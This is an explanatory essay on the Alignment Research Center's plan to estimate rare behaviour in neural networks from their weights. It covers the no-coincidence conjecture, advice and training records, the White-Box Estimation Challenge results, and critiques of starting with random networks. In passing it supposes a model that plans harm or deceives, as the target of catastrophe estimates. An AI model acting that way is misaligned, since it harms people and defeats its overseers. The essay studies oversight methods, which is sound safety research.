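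Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the circuits with wide random neural networks. The rare property becomes that no input from a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. The proposal requires networks that behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson show that wide, deep networks behave this way only if the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero when its input is a standard Gaussian. A ReLU meets this condition only after subtracting about 0.4 from it, so ARC's random networks, which use unshifted ReLUs, do not qualify.

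Dunbar and Aaronson write that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models.

Even if the conjecture were proved, ARC would still need a tighter limit on the advice's length. The conjecture allows advice as long as any fixed power of the circuit's size. For a network with a billion weights, the square of the size would be a billion billion, whereas ARC wants advice about as long as the weights. ARC argues informally for the tighter limit, saying it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more non-redundant structure than its own length. ARC would also need a way to find the advice, which the conjecture doesn't cover.

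### Scrambled weights and unverifiable advice

Cryptographic scrambling (indistinguishability obfuscation) could make it hopeless to search a finished network for advice to give the estimator. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training creates it.

In the rank-one layer, the vector u has length 16, so W stretches the direction v far more than any other, and a standard matrix calculation on the finished weights would find v. If u had length 0.5, the spectrum of a wide matrix would show no sign of v, but the record of the gradient step would still contain it.

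Winer expects that whenever the model learns a fact, including a scientific fact that no person knows, the explaining program can add it to the advice. For example, if a model's plan to cause harm relied on an unknown chemical reaction, the estimate of catastrophe would account for that reaction. Some people ask whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest, and Winer thinks that is very loosely correct.

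This is a reasonable answer to the argument from cryptography, because the explaining program has access to everything the training algorithm does. But it shows only that the argument does not rule out the plan. The method also requires a record of training, so a company that downloaded another developer's finished model without one would have the scrambled-weights problem again.

Another concern is that false advice could produce a false estimate, because the estimator can't verify the advice it uses. ARC replies that, under the train-and-explain claim, estimates based on the explaining program's advice are already accurate on average over training runs. A separate check is unnecessary if developers run that program themselves. Some advice is also impossible to verify, such as a report that the weights are the most extreme of many random draws.

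An estimator given a compressed program can check that G, u and v reproduce W exactly. Checking that G is random is harder, and a second learned direction might be hidden in it.

### The cost of finding advice

Even if good advice exists and training reveals it, finding it may take too much compute. Matolcsi worries that an explaining program would waste compute on things the model never learned. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any connection between them. A program looking for the best explanation of both facts might try to derive the law of gravity and run out of compute before it reached anything relevant to deception. ARC had no method for deciding what to explain first when Matolcsi left in January 2025.

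Paul Christiano, who has since returned to ARC as its executive director, replied in 2026 that the new plan no longer needs one. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC now hopes for a single explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which a program learns during training. The explanation would describe the learned structure of the whole model and help with any typical question. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need n more bits of advice. The explanation could leave out unstructured details, because the estimator would handle those by using more compute.

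This removes the need to rank the model's behaviours by importance, but it requires a description of everything the model has learned. The approach relies on two assumptions, which Christiano (2026) assesses separately in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His main reason for optimism is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. It is unclear how far this record applies to patterns that gradient descent finds in a trillion weights. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

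### Looking for a first example

Winer admits that ARC's ideas about structure are half-baked, and attributes this to the lack of "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Winer thinks good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag". The rank-one layer is too easy to count as such an example, because it has only one learned direction, which is simple to find.

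Readers of ARC's posts have suggested starting with bilinear networks. Each neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together, with no other activation function. One commenter on *ARC progress update* expected such layers to be easier to prove things about than ordinary MLPs, and pointed out that they perform almost as well as SwiGLU, a similar kind of layer common in language models. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* describes a way to compare bilinear networks directly from their weights, and also recommends networks of one to four bilinear layers for formal analysis.

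The appeal for ARC is that a bilinear network is a polynomial. If a single layer has weight vectors aₖ and bₖ and output weights cₖ, its average output on standard Gaussian inputs is

Σₖ cₖ · (aₖ · bₖ),

which is exact for any weights, trained or random. Each further layer doubles the degree, so four layers give a polynomial of degree 16. The average is still a finite sum, without the infinite series that a ReLU brings in.

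The sum can still be far too long to write out. With 256 inputs, a general polynomial of degree 16 has about 3 × 10²⁵ coefficients. An estimator would have to work with the layers' weight matrices and find an efficient way to combine them, which is a simpler form of the summation problem from ARC's partly trained networks. ARC's researchers say they are already studying this as a problem in its own right. Estimating the probability of rare events would remain hard even in a bilinear network, because the probability that a polynomial exceeds a threshold is not a finite sum of this kind.

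## Whether random networks are the right place to start

Most of the published results from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are about random, untrained networks. ARC calls this approach a bet. It plans to build good estimators for random networks first, then work out how to adapt them at each step of training.

A reader of the contest announcement asked what knowledge the bet was based on. Hilton replied that the existence of a good estimator for trained networks is a special case of the matching sampling principle. ARC believes the principle mainly because it seems to hold in the examples its researchers have studied and they know of no compelling counterexample, and partly because of more philosophical arguments. Approaching trained networks through random ones is a judgement call about how tractable the work is and how much ARC would learn from it.

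ARC's researchers have given the reasons for that judgement in several places. They amount to five premises:

- Every network starts out random. The contest announcement relies on this, as does ARC's comparison with a proof by induction.
- The disorder of random weights is still there after training, underneath the new structure. An ARC researcher wrote this in the contest discussion.
- Current methods can't yet handle that disorder. The same researcher and the announcement both say so.
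- A method that works on any trained network must also work on barely trained ones. This is Mike Winer's argument.
- Failure on random networks would show early that the project should stop. This also comes from the ARC researcher in the contest discussion.

Training does start from random weights, and the contest has produced good evidence that current methods fall short on deep networks. Winer's argument is sound but establishes little. The evidence that disorder persists through training comes only from simple settings, and how useful it is for methods to fail early is a matter of judgement.

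### What the random start implies

Training from scratch begins with random weights, but the methods that work on random networks may not work on trained ones. Similarly, the base case and the inductive step of a proof by induction can use unrelated methods. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, describes random networks as a tractable setting in which to develop a toolkit for later use. One entrant wrote that trained MLPs would be a more motivating problem, because different techniques should work on them.

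Small examples differ in how much they rely on the theory of random networks. In the layer with one learned direction, the estimator fixes the value of the shared signal, which leaves an ordinary random network, so cumulant propagation produces most of the estimate. In the 10-weight network that ARC analysed by hand, the estimate came from the geometry of six linear pieces and used nothing from that theory.

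Winer, posting as Mikewins, treats untrained networks as a limiting case of trained ones. But a general method may have to handle a special case even if solving that case helps little with the rest. For example, a program that sorts any list must handle lists with one item, but solving that case doesn't help with the others.

Developers could also manage without estimates for barely trained networks, which are unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe. The train-and-explain claim concerns the estimator's performance only on the final weights. The explaining program must follow the training run from the start, though it has nothing to record at that point.

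### Disorder beneath the structure

The ARC researcher's case for the second premise draws on interpretability research, which tries to explain what the parts of a network do. Researchers investigating a behaviour often reach a point where what remains is a tangle of small effects. Nobody can then tell whether the explanation is nearly complete or is missing the important part. If ARC could already handle a random network completely, it could follow training and check whether its methods still worked as each new piece of structure appeared. "Understanding" here means only that an algorithm uses the weights to answer concrete questions accurately, whether or not a person can follow it.

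Small effects matter in random networks. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports a test by a contestant called ely2sh, who ran the contest's networks on 1,024 test inputs and removed the neurons that fired least often. Removing neurons that fired fewer than 8 times barely changed the error of the final estimate, but removing those that fired fewer than 16 times doubled it.

There is weaker evidence that such disorder survives training. In the theory of a single large gradient step, the step adds a learned direction to the initial random weights and otherwise leaves them nearly intact. But in the best image networks that Martin and Mahoney examined, no threshold separated signal from random-looking noise.

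Another reader agreed that random mess matters, but expected the errors left over in a trained network to be structured instead of looking like Gaussian noise. Structured errors would give both an adversary and an efficient estimator more to exploit. The reader asked whether ARC thought it acceptable to model the errors as a Gaussian with a few higher cumulants, or just saw no tractable alternative.

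One possible answer, from the compression proposal in *ARC progress update*, is to put any pattern in the leftover errors into the advice, so that the method for random networks has to deal only with the rest. But the premise then becomes close to a definition of disorder, and the open question is how long the advice must be before the rest behaves like random weights. Two vectors were enough for the layer with one learned direction. If a language model needs advice nearly as long as its weights, the theory of random networks has little disorder left to handle.

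The ARC researcher grants one exception. A network trained for an extremely long time may converge on a simple algorithm, which people could analyse without any theory of disorder. The small transformers that find the largest number in a list come close to this, but the 432-parameter network seems to need nearly all its neurons for a task that can be stated in one sentence. A language model has far more to learn, so it seems less likely to end up with one simple algorithm. The exception therefore probably doesn't cover the models ARC most wants to analyse, though some parts of them may simplify in this way.

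The most serious objection is that real trained networks lack the jointly Gaussian behaviour that makes wide random MLPs tractable. Winer concedes this, and would like ARC to face the problem as soon as possible to reduce the risk of the whole project.

Winer also disagrees with *ARC progress update* about what should come next. The update favours random recurrent networks because they can carry out any computation and their reused weights can produce interesting structure. Winer objects that wide random recurrent networks are also jointly Gaussian. He mentions random Boolean circuits and narrow MLPs as alternatives without this property.

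### What the contest found at 32 layers

The White-Box Estimation Challenge, which opened in May 2026, tests whether the random case is solved. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU MLP and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer over Gaussian inputs. The program may use any method, including sampling. In every round, the compute budget is enough for about 65,000 random samples.

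The score is the mean squared error times the share of the budget used, and lower is better. Plain sampling gets the same score with 6,500 samples as with 65,000, because a tenth of the samples gives ten times the mean squared error. In Phase 1, any share below 10% counted as 10%.

The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. According to Hilton, the best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's algorithm with K = 3, combined with small learned networks that took the cumulant estimates as input. Phase 1 kept the width but raised the depth to 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). Hilton expected the added depth to favour methods with a deeper mechanistic analysis than basic cumulant propagation.

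In AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the organisers say that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The table gives results from the public leaderboard in units of 10⁻⁷. Most come from jamesrahenry's census, which a language model helped to compile. The learned entry comes from Pepper's *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026).

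| Approach | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, full budget | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Sampling in evenly spread directions (Kellen Heraty) | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| The same, with an analytic correction (Team Puffi) | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| Analytic, no sampling (Team Puffi) | 27 | 17 |
| Learned, no sampling (Pepper) | 150 | 20 |
| Leading entry, method unpublished (ednacob) | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Heraty and Team Puffi ran the network in the same 66,048 directions, which come from 129 sets of 256 perpendicular lines, with each line used in both directions. Any two lines from different sets meet at the same angle, so the directions cover the sphere very evenly. Heraty proved that, for an infinitely wide version of these networks, no other fixed set of that size with non-negative weights could have an expected error more than about 0.02% lower. Both entries also reduced the computation in each run,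 partly by leaving out neurons that seemed never to fire.

Team Puffi's correction estimated the averages at layer 9 analytically, compared them with the sampled averages there, and used the difference to adjust the final answer. This reduced the mean squared error by 17.6%.

Puffi's purely analytic entry improved on ARC's algorithm by compressing the fourth-order cumulants into at most four patterns. On 30 test networks, it had about half the error of ARC's algorithm with K = 4 and used roughly 1/200 of the compute, but its score was still 2.6 times worse than that of plain sampling. Depth was the main difficulty. Doubling the number of layers multiplied the error by about 4.6 for Puffi's method, 6.5 for ARC's algorithm with K = 3, and 17 with K = 4.

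Pepper took the learned approach furthest, with a program that propagates means, second moments and part of the third-order cumulants through the network, and was trained on 499,000 random networks to correct its own approximations. It still had about four times the error of evenly spread sampling with the same number of operations. Its central component contributed nothing while using 61% of the compute. Learning helped more in a hybrid entry by the contestant mliston, where a small network predicted the error of an analytic estimate, reducing the final error by 17–19% on networks not used in training.

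### How far from solved

The score understates how well the simplest analytic method does. Pepper measured an error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ for covariance propagation, which used 0.8% of the compute budget. Plain sampling with that much compute would do roughly as well, with an error of about 8 × 10⁻⁵. But sampling can use the rest of the budget to reduce its error 125-fold, whereas covariance propagation doesn't improve with more compute, and higher-order methods quickly require too much. Pepper found that carrying the full table of third-order cumulants would take between 1.4 and 3.4 times the whole budget.

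jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling over a grid of widths and depths, again at equal compute. At width 64, sampling overtook the analytic method before 24 layers. At width 1,024, the analytic method stayed ahead until at least 48 layers. The Phase 1 shape fell almost exactly on the boundary, with an error ratio of 1.04. Depth relative to width therefore matters a great deal, and language models are much wider than they are deep. Pythia-12B, for example, has 36 layers of width 5,120. This comparison favours ARC's approach, although Pythia is neither an MLP nor random.

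Other experiments suggest that analytic methods have room to improve. The contestant trim_qewas replaced the estimated statistics inside an analytic method with their true values. With exact means and covariances, the score would have been 0.55 × 10⁻⁷. Adding the exact third and fourth cumulants of each single neuron would have brought it to 0.08 × 10⁻⁷, better than the leading entry in the table. In *Predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry concludes from the same kind of result that formulas lose Phase 1 as a class, since even the perfect version would only have tied for second place. But that ranking included scores that the organisers later removed as anomalous. The statistics seem to contain enough information, but computing them efficiently is still an unsolved problem.

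These rankings are provisional. They come from 50 public networks, which one participant calculated were an unusually easy sample, and the prizes depend on new networks. Most entrants also kept their methods private. One entrant scanned 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own, almost all undocumented. The leading entry has about a fifth of the error of the evenly spread directions, and its author hasn't explained how it works.

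For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower (width 1,024, 16 layers) to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. An entry from August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), suggests that this worked. It blends a form of covariance propagation (weight 0.75) with sampling (weight 0.25). If the two errors are unrelated, those weights are best when covariance propagation has a third of sampling's mean squared error. Blending would then reduce covariance propagation's error by 25%, close to the write-up's reported 24.85% improvement over its baseline.

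Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. According to a contestant's forum post, the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, but no final results appear to be public as of early December. The organisers have promised a report comparing the submitted methods with baselines. For now, the evidence supports ARC's premise that nobody has a satisfactory mechanistic method for deep random networks of moderate width.

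### Whether the contest's methods would survive training

Many of the techniques that did well in the contest depend on conditions that real networks don't meet. For example, averaging over 66,048 directions relies on Gaussian inputs and networks without bias terms, so it would lose its advantage on an image classifier.

Some analytic entries depend on constants fitted to random networks. For example, multiplying one standard estimate by about 0.992 makes its error three times smaller. Two teams independently found nearly the same number, but nobody has derived it, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for trained weights. trim_qewas also found that a tuned analytic method can rely on errors that cancel one another. Replacing the method's estimated variances with the true ones made its answer 8.5 times worse. Training could change the errors so that they no longer cancel.

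In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center expresses less interest in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants. The highest-scoring entry may therefore matter less for trained networks than a slower one whose source of accuracy is clear. Puffi's analytic entry is an example of the second kind because it addresses a problem that also arises in trained networks, which is deciding which high-order information to keep, although its coefficients were fitted to random networks.

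### Why the contest leaves out trained networks

Two entrants asked for trained MLPs. Hilton replied that entrants could then fit predictors offline, and that these would be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat. Once the organisers had fixed a training recipe, entrants could use it to train many networks themselves and fit a formula to the networks' sampled averages. The compute wouldn't count against the budget because they would do this before the contest program ran.

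Testing on fresh networks would not prevent this, because they would come from the same recipe. One entrant had already built a transformer that reads the weights of a trained MLP and extracts strings the MLP has memorised. It was faster than sampling but slower than gradient-guided search. This entrant agreed that a contest on trained networks could be easy to game unless it demanded very precise numerical answers.

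Using random networks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because predictors can be fitted to random networks too. Pepper's predictor was fitted to half a million of them, and the warm-up round also included learned components. Pepper's predictor still did worse than sampling, perhaps because random networks share fewer regularities for a predictor to learn.

Hilton's reason is a good one for a contest with cash prizes. A fitted predictor would also be of little use for ARC's purpose, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe by sampling and then fit a formula to it. But with trained networks excluded, no result from the contest can show whether a method works on them. A contest could perhaps limit offline fitting by keeping the training task secret until the estimator runs. Hilton says that ARC may consider a contest on trained networks.

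### What random networks leave out

In his critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi says his biggest fear is about facts that a model learned from data and that nothing inside the model explains, such as "Obama" following "Barack". A random network with Gaussian inputs contains no such facts, so even complete success on random networks would not address this problem. Matolcsi says that while he worked at ARC, the team often postponed its hardest questions until it could solve this problem, on which it had made little progress.

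He raises a related problem about tools. If a model answers questions by running code or searching the internet, its success depends on how those tools behave, which the weights don't determine. An estimate deduced from the weights would also need a description of the outside world.

ARC's replies have changed over time. In 2025, one of its researchers suggested first finding a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, and leaving facts about data until later. Matolcsi answered that such a framework would still have to deal with those facts. After talking to colleagues, the researcher agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid them. The only exception they found was estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they didn't consider compelling. The researcher still thought the problem would be easier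 to solve once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but saw value in some parallel work on it.

In a 2026 reply, Paul Christiano defends starting with random networks more firmly. ARC would represent facts about the outside world as flexibly as machine learning does, and learn them by making predictions. He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail in purely computational settings such as a Python interpreter, where everything has an explanation in principle. On this view, handling facts about the outside world, which random networks leave out, is the easier part of the problem.

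In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer points out that Matolcsi's critique came before much of what is now central to ARC's agenda. The matching sampling principle now provides a clear target, which weakens Matolcsi's complaint that ARC had none, but not his point about data. It makes sense to try Gaussian inputs first because a method that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on photographs, but success on Gaussian inputs is no evidence about photographs.

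The disagreement is partly about how likely the ambitious plan is to succeed. Matolcsi wrote that people at ARC usually gave it a 10–20% chance, which would be enough to justify the work. His own estimate was much lower, though he thought the research might well produce a useful practical technique.

### Whether failure would come early

The ARC researcher in the contest discussion thinks good algorithms for random networks probably exist, and that nobody has found them because so few people have tried. If they don't exist, ARC wants to find out soon and give up. Christiano likewise welcomes the agenda's bolder predictions because they should make it succeed or fail faster.

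Failure is harder to define. When sampling did best in Phase 1, the organisers changed the shape of the networks. This was reasonable, since ARC's theorem concerns networks that get wider at a fixed depth, and ARC would learn little from a contest where everyone samples. But any disappointing result could be blamed on the shape of the network or the lack of a better algorithm. The matching sampling principle is the claim that a suitable estimator exists, which a few months of unsuccessful searching can't refute. ARC does not appear to have published a width, depth and deadline at which it would stop. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano commits to focusing on the core agenda for six months, but doesn't present this as a deadline for the project.

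Stopping could also be a mistake. Winer guesses that many simple trained networks are not much harder to estimate than random MLPs, and possibly easier. Failure on random networks would rule out a single estimator that works at every stage of training, but estimators tailored to particular trained networks might still be possible and useful.

The opposite risk is that ARC spends years on deep random networks and only then discovers that its methods fail on trained ones. Its algorithm already beats sampling easily on shallow random networks, so ARC could test it on trained versions of those now, before it has a solution at 32 layers.
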